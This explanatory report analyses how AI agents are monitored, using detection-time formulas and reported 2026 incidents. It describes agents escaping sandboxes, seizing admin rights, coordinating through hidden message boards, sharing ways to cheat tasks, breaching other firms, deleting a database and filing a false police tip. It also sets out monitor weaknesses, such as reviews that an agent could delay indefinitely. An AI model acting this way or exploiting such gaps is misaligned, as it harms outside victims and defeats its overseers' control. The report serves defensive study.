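# Monitoring AI agents: what it detects, what it cannot prevent, and what the extra data costs

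## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does and searching the record for harmful or unauthorized actions. Companies have long monitored ordinary software in a similar way, mostly for errors and slow responses. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a guidance page for companies that build or use agents, says this is no longer enough because the same request can lead to different behavior on different runs, and because uptime and error rates are poor signs of whether an AI system is working properly. NIST, the US standards institute, calls monitoring after deployment crucial to the confident adoption of AI, and its 2026 report on the subject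 largely lists gaps, barriers and open questions.

### What there is to record

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads a dozen files in the repository (the project's folder of code), runs the test, opens a web page with a software library's documentation, changes two lines of code and runs the test again.

The model only produces text. To open a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example the shell and the command `npm test`. A program around the model carries out the call on the programmer's machine and sends the result back as text, and the model then writes its next call. Software can record data at several points in each pass through this loop. Telemetry is the data that software automatically records about what an agent does, and for this task it could include the following.

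| Kind of telemetry | What it would hold for this task | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The time, the tool, the duration, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the cost | Whoever runs the agent program, and the model's provider |
| Tool calls with arguments | The path of each file, the exact command, the address of the web page | The same parties |
| Full content | The programmer's request, the text of the files and of the page, the output of the test, the model's answers | The same parties |
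| Chain of thought | The reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers | The provider, and others only if the provider passes it on |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the model computes inside its network while it processes the text | Whoever runs the model itself |
| Network logs | Each connection from the machine, with its destination, time and size | Whoever runs the machine or its network |

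A trace puts such pieces in order. It is the ordered record of one agent session: instructions, model output, tool calls and their results.

These kinds of data would reveal different parts of an attack. Suppose the documentation page contains a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a stranger, and the agent obeys it (security researchers call this a prompt injection). The metadata would show only that the agent used the browser and then the shell, as it might in an innocent session. The tool calls would show which page the agent opened and which command sent the passwords. Only the full content would show the planted instruction that caused the leak. The chain of thought might show how the model came to follow that instruction, though a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acts. The network log would show the outgoing connection even if someone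 had switched off the agent's own logging.

Products tend to record the least detailed data in this range unless the customer asks for more. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual page on exporting telemetry from the coding agent Claude Code, describes an export that is off until a firm turns it on. The events then include token counts, cost, whether someone allowed or denied a tool call, and the length of each prompt but not its text. Separate switches add the text of prompts, the model's responses, the arguments of tool calls, the content that goes into and out of tools, and the complete requests and responses, which contain the whole conversation so far. Claude Code always removes the model's thinking from these requests and responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared convention, still in development, for logging agents, similarly recommends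 recording the name of the responding model and the token counts, and makes recording messages and system instructions optional.

Microsoft advises firms to go further and log user inputs, system responses and the arguments, permissions and outputs of every tool call, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Microsoft also tells them in the same guidance to weigh this need against privacy, data minimization and retention requirements. A company can therefore truthfully say it monitors its agents whether it keeps only a list of times and tool names or a copy of everything the agents read.

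### From record to response

A record has no effect until a person or a program examines it. Six stages separate the agent's action from any reaction to it, and each has its own cost.

1. **Capture.** Software on the machine, in the agent program or at the provider writes down events as they occur. The cost is to privacy, since a second copy of whatever the agent handled may now exist.
2. **Storage.** The company keeps the record for a retention period, the time before it deletes the data. It must pay for the space and protect the store from intruders.
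3. **Automatic screening.** A monitor, which is a program and often itself an AI model, examines the telemetry and flags suspicious activity. The cost is computing.
4. **Alert.** The monitor sends a flag to a person or to an automatic response. The cost is false alarms.
5. **Human review.** A reviewer reads the alert and decides what to do about it. The cost is skilled people's time.
6. **Response.** Someone stops the agent, withdraws its access or repairs the damage. The cost is interrupted work, including legitimate work if the alert was wrong.

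A customer who buys the first stage does not automatically get the others. Claude Code emits only raw events, and Anthropic leaves anomaly detection, session comparison and alerting to the customer's own security software. *13 million tool calls*, by the search and security software maker Elastic, describes how the company records its own engineers' coding agents and shows what such software might look for. Files with connection settings often hold passwords, but agents read them all the time, so an alert on every read would be useless. Elastic instead compares each machine with its own normal level. If a machine usually shows about four such reads a day, twenty in one hour, in folders outside the current project, are worth checking.

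An invented example shows how to measure whether the stages work. A company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a week, and its monitor examines 8,000 of them. Its coverage, the share of agent activity it examines, is 80 percent. Ten of the examined sessions contain a harmful action, and the monitor flags nine of those ten, so its recall, the share of harmful cases examined that it flags, is 90 percent. It also flags 80 of the 7,990 harmless sessions, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases examined that it flags, is about 1 percent. With one alert per flagged session, reviewers receive 89 alerts. Nine of them concern a real problem, so the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is about 10 percent.

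A monitor can thus have high recall and a low false positive rate and still send its reviewers mostly false alarms, because harmless sessions so heavily outnumber harmful ones. Recall also leaves out whatever happened in the 2,000 sessions that the monitor never examined. (The word "coverage" needs some care. Microsoft uses it for the share of a firm's AI systems that send out logs and traces at all, which can be complete while a monitor reads only a small part of what arrives.)

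Two further measures are detection time (D), which runs from the start of a harmful action to the first alert about it, and response time (R), which runs from that alert to effective containment. If an agent begins to copy customer data at 10:00, the alert goes out at 10:20 and a reviewer cuts off the agent's access at 11:00, then D is 20 minutes, R is 40 minutes and the copying can go on for the full hour. Time an alert spends unread in a queue counts toward R, so a faster monitor doesn't shorten it.

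### Recording an action and refusing it

Security professionals distinguished between noticing a violation and stopping it long before AI agents existed. NIST defined both kinds of control in a July 2002 guide to risk management, which it withdrew in 2012. In the guide, preventive controls, such as access control, encryption and authentication, "inhibit attempts to violate security policy". Detective controls "warn of violations or attempted violations" and include intrusion detection and audit trails, the direct predecessors of an agent's trace. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls*, an extract from a textbook for security professionals, adds a third type, the corrective control, which attempts to reverse the impact of an incident. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002 distinguishes the three by when they act. According to a summary by the audit firm Schellman, a preventive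 control acts before a threat occurs, a detective control when it occurs and a corrective control afterwards.

A preventive control stops an agent's action before it takes effect, for example by withholding a permission or blocking network access. A detective control reveals an action during or after its execution. A corrective control repairs the damage, for example by restoring overwritten files from a backup. These types are not interchangeable, and the US GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes preventive controls.

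The same monitoring software can be detective or preventive depending on a single setting. Elastic's engineers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor has hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where it starts an outside program and sends it a description of what is happening, such as a session starting, the agent editing a file, or a command about to run. At some of these points, Cursor waits for the program's reply before proceeding. The reply "allow" lets the action proceed, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" makes Cursor ask the user for confirmation.

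Elastic attached a script of about 280 lines to these hooks. In the company's words, the script "approves everything and records everything". Elastic chose this design because it wanted to see what agents did without disrupting anyone's work, and it expected engineers to uninstall a system that slowed them down. It still had to register the hooks that can block actions, because they provide the richest data, including the text of a command before it runs and Cursor's only notification that a file is being read.

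Because of that decision, the script sends its approval first and only then writes the log entry, so that a full disk or a faulty log file cannot hold up the agent. If the script crashes before it replies, Cursor by default lets the action go ahead, so a fault in Elastic's script can at worst leave a line missing from the log. A company can reverse that default for a hook that is meant to block. Because the approval comes first, nothing Elastic later finds in the log can have affected whether the command ran. If the script had a rule for replying "deny", it would be a preventive control, even with the same hook and data.

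A blocking check is one that an action must pass before the agent can carry it out. Asynchronous monitoring examines actions while or after the agent carries them out, without delaying them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary of research on how AI companies watch their own agents, uses the word "offline" for review after execution, one form of asynchronous monitoring. A blocking check has to judge a command before its result exists, while the agent waits. An asynchronous monitor can read the whole session, including the outcome of every step, but only after those steps have happened.

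### Who watches whom

What a monitor can see, and what its owner can do about it, depends on who runs it. Three situations recur in practice.

**An AI developer watching its own internal agents.** Companies that build the most advanced models also use agents for their own work, including safety research and training new models. They monitor these agents because, as GovAI describes, a model whose aims differ from its developer's could use this access for sabotage, for instance of efforts to understand AI's risks. Separate AI models read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers assess the flagged activity and decide how to respond. The developer runs the model, the agent program and usually the machines, so it can collect every kind of telemetry in the table. Little is public about how well this monitoring works. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI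 and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. It recommends that developers report figures including their coverage and the time between an attack and its detection.

When **a provider monitors its customers' agents**, the agent works on the customer's machines, but the model behind it runs on the provider's. The provider therefore receives every instruction and tool result that the model needs, and it can also record the model's chain of thought and activations. It sees the output a command returns but not what else the command did on the customer's machine. It also often cannot know what the customer authorized, such as whether the agent was supposed to delete a database. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them, which leaves it much less to search afterwards.

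**A firm can monitor the agents it deploys among its staff.** Elastic, for example, monitored more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users in the first two months. Firms can monitor office agents as well as coding agents. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can send a record of every tool call to the employer's collector, and it includes the text of prompts only if the employer chooses. A firm knows its own rules and systems far better than the provider does, but it depends on the data that the agent's maker exposes. Elastic does not see the model's reasoning, and it chooses not to log prompts, responses or the contents of files. An engineer who signs in to Cursor with a personal account is not covered by the monitoring hooks that Elastic distributes through its company account, and one with administrator rights can remove them. However, a busy machine that suddenly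 sends no events is a warning sign.

The firm also has trouble telling the agent's actions from the engineer's. The agent works under the engineer's account, in processes the engineer started, so a command the model wrote looks the same to ordinary security software as one the engineer typed. Elastic built its log partly to tell the two apart during an incident.

Two of these situations often apply to the same session. When an employee uses Claude Code at work, the employer can log commands and network connections. Anthropic's servers receive the conversation and produce the reasoning text, which the employer's log leaves out.

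## How long does it take to notice that an agent has done harm?

In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, it took between 15 minutes and more than two months to discover the harmful action. Monitors' reading speed explains little of this range. In the best documented case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitors for misbehaving models were not examining the agents' work.

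### What detection time is made of

Four things must happen between a harmful action and the first alert about it. The record of the action has to reach the store from which the monitor reads. Something has to start the monitor, such as the end of the agent's turn, a timer or the end of the session. The monitor may have to work through other sessions before it gets to this one. Then it has to do the screening itself. These steps follow one another, so detection time is their sum:

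D = t_data + t_start + t_queue + t_screen

The queue in this sum is the time a session waits for the monitor to examine it. Time an alert spends waiting for a human reviewer counts toward response time (R) instead. If the monitor never examines the session, or examines it and misses the harm, D lasts until someone reports the harm, which may never happen.

Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour session at 9:00 and begins copying a customer database to an outside server at 10:00. The log entry takes two minutes to reach the company's store. The monitor has a ten-minute backlog and, for simplicity, takes five minutes to read a transcript of any length. The table shows D for three ways of starting the monitor.

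| The monitor starts | t_data | t_start | t_queue | t_screen | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the session ends, at 17:00 | 2 min | 6 h 58 min | 10 min | 5 min | 7 h 15 min |
| Every half hour, next at 10:30 | 2 min | 28 min | 10 min | 5 min | 45 min |
| As soon as the log entry arrives | 2 min | 0 | 10 min | 5 min | 17 min |

Doubling the company's computing power would halve the backlog and the reading time, saving seven and a half minutes in each case. That is nearly half of the 17 minutes but less than 2 percent of the 7 hours and 15 minutes.

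Waiting until a session ends to review it delays detection by the time left in the session when the harm began. For harm in the first minute, that is almost the whole session. If harm is equally likely at any moment, the average delay is half the session. If the monitor instead reviews the agent's work at regular intervals, the average delay is half an interval and the maximum is one interval, however long the agent works. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but agents can work for hours without a break.

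Late review is still useful because some harm can be recognized only when several steps are read together. A company can screen at intervals and again at the end if it is willing to pay for reading some of the text twice.

Starting the review at the end of each turn can delay it for a long time when an agent works alone. A turn lasts from a user's request until the agent hands control back. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, they found that the monitor started only when the agent returned control to the user. An agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work, so t_start had no upper limit.

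They also found that between May and July, the monitor may have failed to review about 10 percent of the traffic it should have covered from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The exercise was a pilot that tested the version in use until July 21, and OpenAI could withhold details it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

### The Hugging Face incident, hour by hour

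In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted internally.

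Many of the 898 tasks were too hard, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents looked elsewhere for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists warnings the company had received before this. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed instances of both the messaging and the internet access around that time. On June 26, agents gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory.

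The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to find open services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found the takeover. They rebuilt the service and closed the route to administrator rights, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

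At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. By 16:01, the agents had made a new message board by writing messages into folder names. At 09:41 on July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Agents breached Hugging Face's own systems on July 11. At 04:38 a production server opened a data file the agents had crafted and returned secret credentials. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the production servers. By July 13 agents had run code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

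Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in its July disclosure, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity on their own infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, so it had detected the intrusion within five days. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to finding and investigating the breach. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system but did not know which model it used. On July 17, after learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

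A cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 on July 19 that accounts connected with Artifactory were making unusual calls to an identity service, which controls who may access what. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21.

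The delay depends on which event you count from. The July 19 alert came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8, and a little over eight days after the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets. OpenAI needed another day to connect the alert to the leak. But the port-sweep alert on June 27 came no more than 28 hours after the agents took over Artifactory, and two weeks before the breach. The detection delay for that earlier takeover was short, and the time was lost in how people handled the alert. OpenAI has since written that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

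Most of these times come from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which includes the break-in but not the six days before the alert. Early press accounts differ slightly. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, relying on Reuters, dates the first escape attempts to July 9, while OpenAI's own timeline dates the internet access to July 8.

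Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored for this kind of behavior by using AI models to examine the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Sources had told Reuters in July that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI said at the time that the reports contained inaccuracies, but did not specify any.

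So t_start never ended, and the discovery depended on a conventional security tool. That tool reacted to what the agents did inside OpenAI, six days after the last recorded activity at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the tool would not have raised this alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigators.

### Would OpenAI's later monitors have been faster?

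OpenAI claimed in August that the monitoring it had by then deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. On October 29 it gave a more exact figure, after replaying the agents' recorded behavior with its newest monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, which in the real incident would have been more than 30 hours before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the same figures. The reconstruction is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

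The figures don't fit the July timeline very well. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8, and an alert half an hour later would have come about 76 hours before Hugging Face's secrets leaked. "More than 30 hours" is true of 76, but it would be odd for OpenAI to understate its own success that much. The replay probably counts from a later escape. The timing would fit better if it was the one late on July 9, when an agent that had broken out of its sandbox got past OpenAI's outbound network controls. In that case, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first internet access two days earlier.

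The test was also easier than a new incident would be. When OpenAI reviewed its old training and evaluation runs after July, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding those kinds of behavior. If the replayed monitors included these improvements, OpenAI tested them partly on the incident used to improve them. The replay still shows that the agents' recorded reasoning and actions contained enough information for a monitor to raise an alarm early.

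A real case from September 2026 is better evidence of detection speed. During a training run, a model used DNS (the system that translates website names into network addresses) to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dated this to September 20 and reported that the agent had queried an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

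OpenAI's earlier system rated the severity of an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a news article on the monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026. This figure can't be compared directly with the 15 minutes, because it is counted from the end of the interaction. If an agent did harm in the first minute of an eight-hour interaction, a system that met the 30-minute mark could still have a D of about eight and a half hours.

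OpenAI's August report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is "surfaced". Those 30 minutes start even later, once a monitor has flagged something. In October OpenAI wrote that its highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Of all these figures, only the one from the DNS case is timed from the start of a real harmful action.

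The bigger change between March and October is in what OpenAI monitors. The March system watched internal coding agents, so an evaluation like ExploitGym could have run for weeks without the system checking it. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. The new system has several layers. Outside the most advanced training runs, it sends alerts only during working hours or, for internal Codex use, not at all. People may therefore take much longer to notice a harmful action on a Friday night than they took to notice the September escape.

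### Cases that took weeks or months

Among cases with exact dates, the longest delay in noticing harm involved a false report to the police. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. local time on July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

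Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, after 72 days, and stopped the process that had produced it. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), a news report based on the BBC's. The police called the delay "unacceptable". CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* reports that the police's own system had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That limited the damage, but it also meant that no detective looked into where the tip came from.

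Anthropic's other large disclosure came on July 30. After OpenAI's incident became public, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its past cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes this to a miscommunication that left the test environment with open internet access. In one case, the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself.

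Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the evaluations went back to April, so the oldest breach could have gone unnoticed for up to four months. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout that time and found the breaches once it had a reason to search them.

The following table brings these cases together, with the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach, in rough order of delay.

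| What happened | Began | Noticed | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the internet through DNS during training at OpenAI | September 20 | September 20 | 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors; a person began reviewing 3 minutes later |
| Agents take over OpenAI's Artifactory | June 26 | June 27 (port-sweep alert); July 5 (takeover found) | About 1 day; 9 days | A security tool; responders repairing the crashed service |
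| Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | May 26 | Late May | A few days at most | An internal team at OpenAI |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 16 at the latest | At most 5 days | Hugging Face's security team and its own AI |
| The same break-in, as OpenAI learned of it | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | OpenAI's responders, after an alert about other activity |
| A model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Anthropic |
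| Models break into three organizations during Anthropic's evaluations | April at the earliest | Between July 21 and 30 | Up to 4 months | Anthropic, searching old transcripts |

In a case involving Australia's Medicare health system, an OpenAI agent hacked a government website and accessed private data. OpenAI apologized in September, so the breach had been discovered by then, but it is unclear how long that took.

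OpenAI's monitors had the shortest delay in the table. But a single case is weak evidence for a general claim about monitors, and OpenAI chose to publicize this one when it presented its new system. In the other cases, noticing the harm depended heavily on circumstances: a service crashed, a victim had good defenses, or another company's scandal prompted a search.

Outsiders sometimes notice first. In June, agents that could only send requests to read web pages found a public wiki where such requests could also change the text. A volunteer moderator restored the front page nine times. The activity stopped on June 22, the day after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs. Four researchers later found the episode by working out what sort of site a restricted agent would look for. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* concludes that "nothing automated caught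 any of this".

### What the table leaves out

The table omits harms that people will notice only later or never, which makes detection look faster than it is. If agents caused ten incidents on September 1, and companies noticed five of them after one day and the other five after 200 days, a table compiled in early December would contain only the first five. It would show an average delay of one day, although the true average is about 100 days.

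Companies also choose what to publish, which can bias the table in the other direction. They may never publicly report an agent that a monitor catches within minutes, before it affects anyone outside the company, while a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet. The table shows that delays of minutes and of months both occur, but not how common each is.

Tests of monitors can miss harm in a similar way. OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with further cases. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that employee reports are "a pretty low bar" and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The comparison leaves out any harm that both the employees and the monitor missed. Somebody has to search the old records to find such harm, as Anthropic did in July. Before that search, a table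 like this one would have included none of the three breaches.

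## Why does noticing harm not prevent it?

A monitor can raise an alert only after an agent has done something that warrants one, and someone must then act before the harm is complete. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, expressed this timing problem as a formula in the journal article *Time-based security explained* (1998) and the book *Time Based Security* (1999).

### The race between harm and response

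The idea comes from physical security. The strength of a bank vault is the time a torch needs to burn through its wall. A vault that holds for an hour protects the money if the alarm rings and the police arrive within that hour. Schwartau's condition for a secure system is therefore:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, D is the detection time, and R is the response time. An agent often already has access to the systems it damages, so for an agent it makes sense to measure P from the first harmful step until the damage is complete.

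In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau applied the formula to a company network. Suppose a detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying the staff on duty takes 2 minutes, getting someone into position to act takes 5, and fixing the problem takes 2. R is then 9 minutes, and D + R is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Nobody knows how long a network's defenses will hold against a new attack, so he cautiously sets P to zero, which means an intruder can act freely for all of D + R. Instant detection would shorten that time by less than 2 percent.

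Schwartau calls reaction "a completely overlooked component of security". He notes that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

More telemetry mainly affects D. At best it brings the alert forward to the moment the harm begins, and the condition becomes P > R. If a company needs 20 minutes to cut off an agent, no amount of data will let it stop a harm that takes 10. (A fuller trace may help a reviewer understand an alert sooner, but it doesn't wake the reviewer up or give anyone authority to stop the agent.)

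An earlier alert also can't undo completed steps. Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to copy a customer database to an outside server, D is 15 minutes and R is 45 minutes. By the time someone cuts it off, the agent has copied 10 percent of the records. With instant detection, 7.5 percent would still have ended up on the outside server.

### Three speeds of harm

The shortest detection time among the incidents in the previous section was fifteen minutes, in OpenAI's DNS case. Fifteen minutes is therefore an optimistic value of D for testing the condition on real cases.

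On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent took 9 seconds to delete the database and its backups, using a single request to the company's cloud host, Railway.

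In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and sent it to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API deleted the database immediately, with no way to undo it.

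With D = 15 minutes, the first alert would have come almost 15 minutes after the data was gone. An instant alert would have helped only if someone could have stopped the request within 9 seconds.

On November 28, 2025, researchers at the security company Sysdig observed an intruder take over a company's Amazon cloud account in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*). The intruder started with test credentials that someone had left in publicly accessible storage, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. Techzine reports that these credentials allowed the intruder to change a small program in the account so that it created and returned access keys for an administrator. The style of the code suggested that an AI model had written it. The attacker was a human with AI help,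 not an AI agent that caused harm while doing its assigned work, but the case shows how fast such a theft can happen.

An alert after 15 minutes would have come seven minutes after the intruder gained full control. It could still have limited what the intruder did next, but the defenders would have had more to do, because replacing the leaked test credentials would not have cancelled the new administrator keys. So a late alert can also lengthen R.

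Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate collecting credentials. They went from one developer's computer to full administrative control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours. Fifteen minutes is a small part of an attack that long, and even a slow team could have stopped it before the end.

The table shows how much time would be left to respond in each case. It assumes 72 hours for the last attack, whose exact length is unknown.

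| Harm | P | Time left for R if D = 15 minutes | Time left for R if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the PocketOS database | 9 seconds | None | 9 seconds |
| From leaked credentials to administrator keys | 8 minutes | None | 8 minutes |
| From a developer's computer to control of the cloud | Up to 72 hours | Up to 71 hours 45 minutes | Up to 72 hours |

A long intrusion also includes harms that happen quickly. In what Redwood Research calls a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, the agents obtained secret credentials with a single crafted file at 04:38 on July 11 and ran their first command on a production server at 16:07. With D = 15 minutes and R = 45 minutes, defenders would have contained the attack at 05:38, too late to protect the credentials but more than ten hours before the first command.

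The fastest of these harms turned out to be reversible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. It says the agent's request only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

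A leak is hard to reverse. Hugging Face could make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it could not erase the agents' copies of its private code. If an agent leaked medical records, replacing them would not help. Fast detection therefore matters most for irreversible harms that happen slowly, such as the copying of a large database. Monitoring comes too late to prevent irreversible harms that happen quickly.

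### When someone notices and cannot keep up

So far R has been a fixed number, which assumes that someone is always free to respond. But on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, the harm grew faster than people could undo it. A volunteer moderator had to restore its front page nine times.

In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, September 4, 2026), Seetharaman and Satter described how AI agents had turned a German website into a message board. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, which the agents used to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, which the company had not confirmed when Gulf News published *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*.

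The activity began in May, and the moderator noticed it on June 2, according to Business Today. The moderator deleted pages one by one every evening, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. The researchers estimate that for five days in June, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

At those rates, the wiki gained 300 unwanted pages a day, or 1,500 in five days. The moderator already knew about the problem, so better detection would not have changed this. Deleting those 1,500 pages at 100 a day would have taken about two weeks, even if the agents had stopped at once. After the edits stopped on June 22, the clean-up took about five more weeks.

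Just keeping the number of pages steady would have required four times as many deletions. Switching off editing for a while might have worked better, if the wiki's old software allowed it. This would have disrupted little, since Gulf News reports only about ten edits in the previous 20 years.

A response can also fail because staff lack authority or understanding. After the port-sweep alert in June, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board and let the run continue. Schwartau advises management to agree in advance that, under a given condition, the administrator takes a given step and calls the managers and lawyers afterwards. He had seen companies almost come to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

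### Letting an alert stop the agent

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing activity that its monitoring system flags. According to OpenAI's August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

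Under the rule, uncertainty like that in June should now lead to a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause must be immediate.

If the teams follow the rule, R is at most a little over 30 minutes. With D = 15 minutes, they could stop any harm that takes longer than about 45 minutes, which includes the 72-hour intrusion but not the eight-minute theft. A person has to pause the agent, so the rule gives no protection if nobody answers the page. Software that paused the agent at the moment of the alert would bring R close to zero, but the eight-minute theft would still succeed because D alone is 15 minutes.

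OpenAI does stop some of its customers' agents automatically. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page in OpenAI's developer manual, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can block the rest of a conversation. An agent session consists of many separate requests to OpenAI, and the system can refuse the next request only if it can link it to the flagged conversation. Some ways of connecting to the model make this possible. With others, OpenAI can send an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically. The system does not cover Chat Completions, an older interface, at all.

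OpenAI warns developers that an action may finish before the system flags it, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. Even a message that the block succeeded does not confirm that the agent has stopped. The system can also flag legitimate work, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a mistaken stop can disrupt the customer's work.

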